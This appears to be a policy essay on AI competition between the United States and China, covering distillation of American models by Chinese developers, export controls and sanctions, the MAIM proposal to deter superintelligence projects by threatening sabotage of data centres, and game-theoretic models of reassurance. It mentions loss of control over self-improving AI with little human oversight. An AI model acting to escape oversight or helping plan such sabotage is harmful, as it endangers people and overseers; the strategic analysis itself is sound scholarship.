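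Developers have meanwhile strengthened their own defences. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic bans persistent abusers, caps their usage and bills them for queries it blocks. According to The Tribune, it acknowledged that it had turned away significant revenue. The lost revenue makes its objection more credible, though Anthropic would also lose sales if a copied model attracted its customers.

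Competitors could detect more if they shared information. They have shared some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But uncertainty over what antitrust law allows has limited this cooperation, according to Just Security.

### Access to models

A developer can also refuse to serve a rival, even if it doesn't suspect distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. This restriction depends on who the customer is, so it applies even to a Chinese company that never tried to copy Claude.

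In June 2026, a suspension that was later reversed barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. A restriction based on nationality covers allies as well as rivals. It also treats a foreign employee of an American company as a greater risk than an American who works for a foreign competitor.

American developers withhold access from one another too. After SpaceX, which develops competing models, bought the AI programming tool company Cursor, OpenAI notified Cursor in August 2026 that it would end the company's access to OpenAI's models. A rival that owns a large customer could learn from the outputs that customer buys. The case is evidence that objections to sharing American models are not only a way to hold back China. But OpenAI could act on its own against Cursor, while American developers have asked for government help against Chinese companies.

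The US government is wary of this power when it is the customer. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a memorandum that President Trump signed in June prohibits AI suppliers from disabling or degrading systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves. It also orders agencies to protect advanced models from foreign theft.

Beijing has started to build its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies had to register such exports immediately, before the ministry finished consulting on the draft. Chinese developers have gained users abroad largely by releasing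 their models openly, so strict licensing could reduce some of their influence there.

### How far the accusations justify the response

Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. Both could have contributed, because a company can redesign a model and also train it on a rival's answers. An outsider would need Moonshot's training data, or a comparison with the same model trained without Claude's outputs, to separate the two effects.

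Other Chinese critics question the motive behind the accusations. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai described the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease over China's progress and especially its open models. The complaint has some force because Anthropic has consistently supported export controls and used its own accusations in February to argue for them. It said people wrongly took rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, when much of that progress depended on American models.

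Anthropic also has money at stake. Osmonbekov (2026) connected its dispute with Alibaba to a question for investors, whether a leading developer can defend its advantage against cheaper competitors. A commercial interest makes independent evidence more valuable, but it doesn't make an accusation false, and companies are well placed to notice unusual use of their own products. The government's advisory may be less independent than it appears, since the agencies could have drawn on information from the same companies.

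The accusations also reveal little about how much distillation helped. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The agencies later called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work and pointed to the scale and sophistication of their campaigns. But a company could collect millions of answers that improved its model only slightly. No public estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of Chinese developers' own research, data and chips.

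Anthropic's new defences offer a rough test of whether distillation was essential to Chinese developers. If it was, and the defences work as well as Anthropic says, those developers should find it harder to improve their models. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. One unnamed person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It said the model performed as well as much larger ones and credited a new design. One late model and one anonymous explanation are weak evidence, especially as the new chip rule took effect the same month.

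Even if rivals gain a lot from distillation, trying to block it might not work. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubted that the United States could stop the practice. Just Security cites research suggesting that a few Chinese companies obtain abilities from American models, and that others then copy those abilities from openly released models and published methods. Sanctions on the few companies that use American models directly would do little to stop the others from copying.

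### Whether these measures are red lines

The November chip rule sets out the specific response a red line requires, but mainly against data centres and the countries that host them. An operator that already serves Chinese companies and fails to obtain a licence faces restrictions on future chip supplies. Commerce also said it could impose import restrictions or Entity List designations if countries tolerated evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

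This is close to a red line for a data centre in Malaysia, but closer to a blockade for Moonshot, because the rule applies to any company headquartered in China, whatever it has done. Moonshot cannot keep its access by giving up distillation or promising to train a less capable model. The limit also changes for reasons unrelated to Chinese conduct. Washington relaxed it for the H200 after months of lobbying by Nvidia, then tightened the rules on remote access less than a year later.

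Distillation seems easier to deter with a red line, because a company can choose to stop. But for much of 2026, the US government condemned it without attaching a definite penalty. In his April memo, Kratsios promised only to "explore a range of measures". The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would allow, but not require, the president to freeze the assets of the companies responsible. Osmonbekov noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

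The threat of sanctions over Kimi K3 came in July, after Moonshot released the model and five months after Anthropic publicly accused the company. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. When Washington listed an Alibaba subsidiary that November, it cited the risk of chip diversion instead.

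Just Security defends this discretion as a source of leverage. A president who can delay or drop sanctions can offer to do so if Chinese companies stop, whereas an automatic penalty would leave nothing to bargain with. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, instead calls for specific accountability measures and for policy that links distillation to chip access.

The kind of leverage Just Security describes depends on the other side believing that sanctions are likely. Just Security calls the history of disappointing American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft "a fair warning". A Chinese developer deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to keep distilling Claude could expect to lose accounts but had little reason to expect sanctions.

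## The case for threatening sabotage or force

Export controls and sanctions can slow a rival, but they do little against one that already has the chips and researchers it needs. A government that believes such a rival is close to an overwhelming lead might threaten to damage the rival's AI project before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known proposal for deterrence based on such threats.

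Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is the part of their strategy meant to stop any one state from pulling far ahead in AI. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous abilities from spreading, and staying competitive with China.

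### Why a rival would not wait

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control of the system, and that the system could threaten every country if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable a threatening project rather than wait to see which happens.

Recursive self-improvement could quickly widen a small lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research "intelligence recursion" to distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that developers do now. They also think promises would not calm a rival. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

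A state would also need some way to act on its fear. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt because they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and effort away from competing.

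The possible responses escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was building. It could then turn to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states might never need to escalate far, because the threat alone could lead them to police their own developers.

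The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff stable. States would explain the ladder in advance, tie it to specific security interests and keep discussing where their red lines lie. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a breakaway. They would also let one another verify their activities, for instance by confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

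If both sides expect sabotage, both have a reason to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as the main difference from racing, in which each state tries to slow only the other.

### The forecast in three claims

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, Delaney separates a forecast and a recommendation that people often confuse. The forecast is that threats or acts of sabotage will prevent a state from developing superintelligence alone, and the recommendation is that states should try to bring about such a standoff. He breaks the forecast into three claims, using an example in which the United States leads and China makes the threat, though he thinks the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

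He first claims that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had superintelligence and no other country came close. He puts the chance of this at about 70%. China would probably follow American progress through espionage, and if recursive AI improvement took months or years, China would have time to notice the danger. But influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could misread what it saw.

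Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. Even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and dozens of surviving warheads could deter an attack. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that AI's most important effect on global security would depend on whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence.

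The next claim is that if China had this fear, it would act on it and delay American AI development by at least six months. Delaney gives this a 60% chance. A government that puts its own survival first might accept large risks to protect it, and no American promise could reliably bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. But China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and then it would have no need to attack.

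Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, and he puts the chance that it would at 60% as well. Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But American leaders might think Beijing was bluffing, or refuse to look weak.

Multiplying the three figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works as forecast. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. War is most likely in that case, but not certain, since the United States might simply carry on under attack. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and are mainly useful for showing where people disagree about MAIM.

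### Whether the red line would hold

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out a more detailed test, with seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. David Abecassis, writing in his own name, concludes that MAIM as proposed would probably not be effective or stable.

A red line has to come before the outcome it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce superintelligence. Abecassis replies that this may be too late. A state could move quickly from a permitted use, such as software development without human programmers, to a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. It could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

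Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, and that states could adopt earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic. MAIM only partly meets the condition, because although a recursion may be the most likely route to dominance, a state that kept a few human researchers involved might get much of the benefit without technically crossing the line.

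A state must also be able to tell when its rival crosses the line. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to make the threat credible. Espionage could supply the information without inspections, at least while security at AI companies is poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress as a basic weakness of the proposal.

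Finally, states must be able to communicate the line clearly, and the defenders have a better case on this condition. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work with a somewhat vague line, and that low-level sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far. MAIM could meet this condition if governments talked to each other, but a rival could easily misread a warning delivered by sabotage.

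### Whether a state could and would attack

A threat works only if the rival believes that the state making it can carry it out. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not stop it.

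Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, go further in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a critique released soon after MAIM was published. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their view that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

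How damaging this is depends on what the attack has to achieve. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, but disrupting one project or a vital part of the hardware supply would take far fewer. Delay may also be more useful than Abecassis allows. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-month delay could remove most of the American lead. It would achieve much less if recursive self-improvement had already widened the gap.

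States could also lose some means of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may make surveillance good enough to prevent covert sabotage. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. MAIM would lose its less escalatory options, which a cautious government is most likely to use.

The rival must also believe that the state is willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States could deter China from sabotage. US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to weigh the danger of American dominance against that of nuclear war. They add that governments see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

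Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But as evidence that vague threats work, they cite American threats of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If those threats work, they could protect American data centres too, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument.

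For now, the will to use force is probably MAIM's weakest point. A government might well approve a deniable cyberattack on a rival's AI project, but the rival could reasonably doubt that any government would order a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory on the basis of uncertain intelligence.

### The deterrence calculation

Even a credible threat fails if the rival expects to gain more from crossing a red line than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance of detection, times the chance of a response once detected, times the loss the response would cause. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

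| Chance of detection | Chance of response once detected | Loss from response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | 40% | 100 | 36 |
| 50% | 80% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 72 |

In the first row, a rival that expects to gain more than 20 from crossing the line has no reason to stop. Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases the expected loss to 36, which is enough to deter a rival that expects to gain 30 but not one that expects to gain 50. Better intelligence has a limited deterrent effect if the rival doubts that a response will follow. Even if detection and response were both certain, the expected loss would be only 100.

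The critics think the gains from superintelligence could exceed any such figure. MIRI's essay points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* itself describes the stakes as total, with global dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. A state that believed this might accept even a high risk of being sabotaged.

A larger penalty could help deter the rival. In the first row the rival has a 20% chance of suffering a response, so the loss would have to be more than five times the expected gain. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, similarly proposes that anyone who breaks an AI agreement to gain an advantage should face a punishment out of proportion to that advantage. For MAIM, a larger penalty probably means threatening more than the AI project. Abecassis warns that this would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence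 by punishment, which is usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

A threat to sabotage only the project is also a weak deterrent because, as Rehman and colleagues argued, a state that stops its own project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 60 if it succeeded. With a 20% chance of sabotage, its expected value is 0.8 × 60 − 10, or 38. Stopping is worth 0, so the state should continue unless the chance of sabotage rises above about 83%.

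Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. States could reserve their threats for the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, to push rivals towards safer ones. If a recursion were worth 60 to a rival and slower development 45, the rival would gain only 15 by choosing the recursion, so an expected loss of 20 would be enough to deter it.

This reply is persuasive as long as the slower path remains attractive. A state that thinks its rival is secretly attempting a recursion may expect to lose everything by going slowly, and the extra 15 would no longer describe the stakes. MAIM therefore needs each side to believe the other is holding back too.

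All this assumes the last of the seven conditions, that leaders weigh gains and losses, though they need not do so perfectly. Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might avoid a gamble even when its expected value was favourable, which would help MAIM. But fear of a rival could make them more reckless, and uncertainty about how AI will develop makes gains and losses hard to estimate. Governments might also let private companies press ahead for fear that intervening would make them lose the race. It is plausible that both Washington and Beijing meet the condition in ordinary times, but this is least certain in a crisis, when it would matter most.

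### The risk of escalation

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would burn them both, but either can raise the risk of an accident. Kluth applies this image to the AI race in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. MAIM's ladder would put similar pressure on a rival, since each act of sabotage would slightly raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted.

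The RAND researchers think this risk would be too high. They expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoia, knowing that it might have to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr adds that a state able to reach superintelligence before an attack could then block it, which gives that state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

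Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead frightened states to attack with or without an agreed escalation ladder. Clear warnings and verification would at least make a mistaken attack less likely.

MAIM's proponents are right that rejecting it would not remove a state's reasons for attacking, but this does less to justify adopting it as policy. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may feel bound to do so, even when it would otherwise have waited for better evidence. Whether MAIM makes war more or less likely depends on how far states adopt the talks and verification along with the threat, which is much easier to adopt.

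Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter by itself. But a victim of hidden sabotage might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) explains that nuclear strategists have long worried about a third party drawing two nuclear powers into a war. A third country could do this by damaging an American data centre during a dispute between the United States and China.

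### Leaving data centres open to attack

The proposal's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made deterrence work in that standoff, including an unmistakable red line, a visible attack and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

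Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM relies on acting before a rival gains too much power, so it doesn't require retaliation or a known attacker. This partly answers the comparison, but a state that acts first must still see the danger in time and attack successfully.

Mazarr thinks the difference counts against MAIM. In his account, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order. He would protect AI systems by dispersing, hiding and hardening them, and add formal promises not to attack a rival's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI systems more resilient and would not disrupt American progress.

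MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, while its critics at RAND want them to survive an attack. Delaney notes that a government that preferred MAIM might build its data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and might choose less than the highest level of cybersecurity. The weaker security would make its models easier for criminals and other states to steal.

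Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps that give neither side a complete advantage. If he is right, a state would rarely face an emergency that justified an attack, and resilience would be the safer investment. But if AI systems developing better AI systems could turn a lead of months into lasting dominance, building hardened data centres could frighten a rival into attacking before they were finished.

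In the MIRI essay, Abecassis proposes that states could instead draw their red lines much earlier, around advanced chipmaking or the concentration of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor and to attack successfully. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also turn MAIM into a means of preventing advanced AI altogether, rather than keeping its development slow and balanced.

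Delaney argues that the choice between MAIM and an unopposed American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who expects safety research to fail without a long delay might accept a dangerous standoff, while someone who mainly fears nuclear war probably would not.

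### Whether any government has made the threat

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI projects if they came too close to superintelligence. The nearest recent statement came from China's state security minister, who wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure but made no threat (Gunitsky, 2026, *We're all going to die?*). News reports could have missed a private warning or a passage in military doctrine.

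The absence of a public threat fits Mazarr's observation in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in these terms. American officials believed they could stay ahead, and most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Either country may still have prepared to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects or plan attacks on its data centres. But secret preparations can deter a rival only if it suspects they exist and can guess what would trigger their use.

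## The case for reassuring a rival that fears being overtaken

MAIM relies on threats to stop any state from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. A state that expects to gain such a lead anyway could instead try to persuade its rivals that they would survive, which would give them less reason to attack first.

### How a shift in power can cause an unwanted war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some settlement would always leave both better off than fighting. A common explanation for why states sometimes fail to reach one is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war can also break out between states that know everything about each other, because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain.

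Suppose State A is growing stronger relative to State B. A would promise B a generous share in return for peace now, but once A is stronger it can demand more, and no court will hold it to its promise. B can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, both would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know it would be worthless once A was dominant.

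In one of Powell's models, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide a territory. Either can start a war, which gives the winner everything but destroys a fraction *d* of the value. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*.

Suppose, for example, that war destroys a fifth of the territory's value and that each side has an even chance of winning today. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, of that value. If A's chance of winning later rises to 80%, A could expect 0.64 from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves B with 0.36. B therefore does better to fight now. If A's chance rises only to 70%, B can expect to keep 0.44 and has no reason to fight.

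If war destroyed half the value or more, no shift in power would be large enough to make B fight. A would lose at least half by fighting later, so half the territory would be enough to keep it from fighting. This seems comforting for countries with nuclear weapons only if a later war would be as destructive as an early one, as the model assumes. A decisive strategic advantage would let A win later with almost no destruction. B could then expect to end up with nothing, so under the model's logic it would fight now if it had some chance of keeping something.

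Leaders have considered preventive war for related reasons. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He wondered whether the country would have a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The United States did not start that war, and one letter cannot show how often leaders act on such reasoning. Wider historical tests are difficult because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, they must measure what leaders expected as well as how power shifted.

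AI differs from ordinary economic growth because a state or its companies must choose to invest in it. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from military investment. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, a state would know that investing would provoke a war and would not do it. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a developer is training inside them. In this argument, openness prevents war by discouraging the investment, so it offers little to a state that intends to invest anyway.

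### What the leading state would promise

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* is about how the United States, if it had AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, could show that it would not use AI in this way. They call such use "trampling". Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the United States could keep its lead and build superintelligence, and would not have to preserve a balance of power.

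Patell and Guest argue that by reassuring a rival, the United States would lower the risk of a war that would be very damaging even if it won. This is their reply to Americans who might see reassurance as a needless concession to an adversary. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

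### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of threats to promises of restraint. The leading state is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained leader gains nothing from trampling its rival. Only the leader knows which type it is, though the rival knows the probability of each.

In the model, the leader moves first and chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack, which would end the game. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. That advantage is certain by assumption, which makes reassurance as hard as possible.

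The table gives invented payoffs for a leader that ties its hands, where *m* is the penalty for breaking its promise.

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| No attack, leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack, leader tramples the rival | −*m* | 60 − *m* | −100 |

If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 60, even an aggressive leader has no reason to break it, and the rival can safely hold back without knowing which kind of leader it faces. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive leader would make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then gain 20 by breaking it. The rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the promise itself, because both kinds of leader would make it to avoid an attack.

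The exception is an aggressive leader so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use. With these numbers, a penalty of at least 80 would make such a leader refuse to promise, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

The United States could commit itself by publicly vowing to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest cite survey evidence that the prospect of a damaged reputation can make such assurances more credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that had become dominant.

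Sunk costs work even less well. The United States might spend heavily on research into making AI systems obey rules about sovereignty. A restrained leader would spend no more than 20 on such a signal, because that is the loss it would avoid by preventing a war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and later gain 60 from trampling its rival. It would therefore match any amount that a restrained leader was willing to spend.

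Installment costs, such as a commitment to fund the same research every year, have the same weakness because the leader pays them whether or not it keeps its promise. Funding this research would also be a poor signal because governments and developers already want AI systems that follow their rules.

Reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place assets with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. With a deposit of 60 or more, even an aggressive leader would keep its promise, and the penalty would not depend on voters' anger. But if the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then to break its promise.

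Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to address this problem. The United States could keep many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

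### Why a promise may not last

Any penalty has to be large compared with what the leader could gain later, and AI could change that comparison. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If advanced AI made the United States vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial. In the example, a penalty of 60 would not deter the leader if the gain from domination rose to 300. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

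The type shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive government, or officials may come to want domination once it is within reach. If the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from a war, it should attack when it thinks the chance of such a change is above 20%. Patell and Guest derive this threshold for a leader that is certain to gain a decisive advantage.

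The threshold matters only if a new government would gain more from dominating its rival than it would lose through the penalty. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain one that became aggressive later. A rival therefore has most to fear when a new government wants domination more and the penalty no longer seems large.

### Why partial belief can be enough

A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the United States was about to gain one. Patell and Guest also have doubts, and cite RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) among the work on how hard it would be to limit damage from retaliation.

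This uncertainty makes reassurance much easier. Suppose a rival attacks when its expected loss from not attacking is greater than its loss from war. The expected loss is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, times the chance that the leader abuses it, times the loss from that abuse. The figures below are invented, and the loss from war is again 20.

| Chance of decisive advantage | Chance of abuse | Loss if abused | Expected loss | Does the rival attack? |
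|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 24 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | Yes |

In the first row, the rival is fairly sure that the leader would abuse its advantage, so it attacks. If reassurance lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 50%, the rival holds back, as it would at any estimate below about two thirds. If the leader's advantage were certain, the estimate would have to fall to 20% for the rival to hold back.

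The last row shows how the same reassurance could stop working as AI improves. Once the rival thinks a decisive advantage is as likely as not, the chance of abuse has to fall to 40% to prevent an attack. Reassurance would therefore have to become stronger just as the leader had more reason to break its word. But it might only have to last a few years, if the rival expects to catch up by then.

The calculation also assumes that an attack would remove the danger completely. If it removed only half, an attack in the first row would spare the rival a loss of 12 but cause it a loss of 20. A rival that thought sabotage or missile strikes would only delay the leader might hold back even without reassurance.

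### Making the harmful act impossible

A leader could avoid relying on penalties if it gave up the means of overpowering its rivals. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States could build AI systems that could not design overwhelming weapons, or that could but always refused.

Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that the known systems had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems without them. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that had no such limits. Developers could try to pass the limits down from one generation of AI to the next, but this would make mistakes harder to correct and could help someone lock in bad rules.

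Limits on weapons might be easier to check. Patell and Guest discuss Eric Drexler's idea of active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that switched itself off over a rival's territory would need only to detect its own location. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered enough of the arsenal and the United States could not remove them or build unrestricted replacements.

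Another idea is to automatically lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since a complaint could restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty would be hard to escape, but a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today and are not sure it should.

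### What Washington could do sooner

The United States could start with less drastic steps. Its diplomats could emphasise uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as curing diseases, and try to learn whether American assurances were working. A government can give private assurances without meaning them, but regular contact would give a rival fresh evidence about whether American intentions were changing.

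Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. A government with access to the model itself could easily train it to ignore this rule, so the rule would work better as a public commitment than as a barrier. Chips that prevent certain uses of AI might be harder to evade, but could take several years to develop.

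The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could open its most secret weapons programmes to more oversight. At present the defence secretary can limit reports on some of them to a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest would end this exception for weapons developed with AI. But a rival could take a new rule about such weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have them, and be alarmed rather than reassured.

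Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would matter. A failed 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces fought for more than a week, whereas an AI-enabled attack might be over much sooner and involve no troops. Patell and Guest would also close gaps in the covert action rules that can let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

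A government might not follow rules like these under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised on the American response to an AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Although these were only exercises, a rival could reasonably doubt that the government would keep to a duty to consult Congress in a real crisis.

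### Whether rivals would believe it, and how likely they are to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the idea that states could trust a competitor with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust. The signalling game largely supports Hendrycks and Khoja when a rival is certain that the leader will become dominant, because only an enormous penalty would make the leader's promise believable. Their conclusion is too strong when the rival is less certain, since the rival could hold back while still distrusting the leader.

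Even a sincere promise not to trample anyone also does not reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. If this danger added 6 to the expected loss of 15 in the example, the rival would attack after all.

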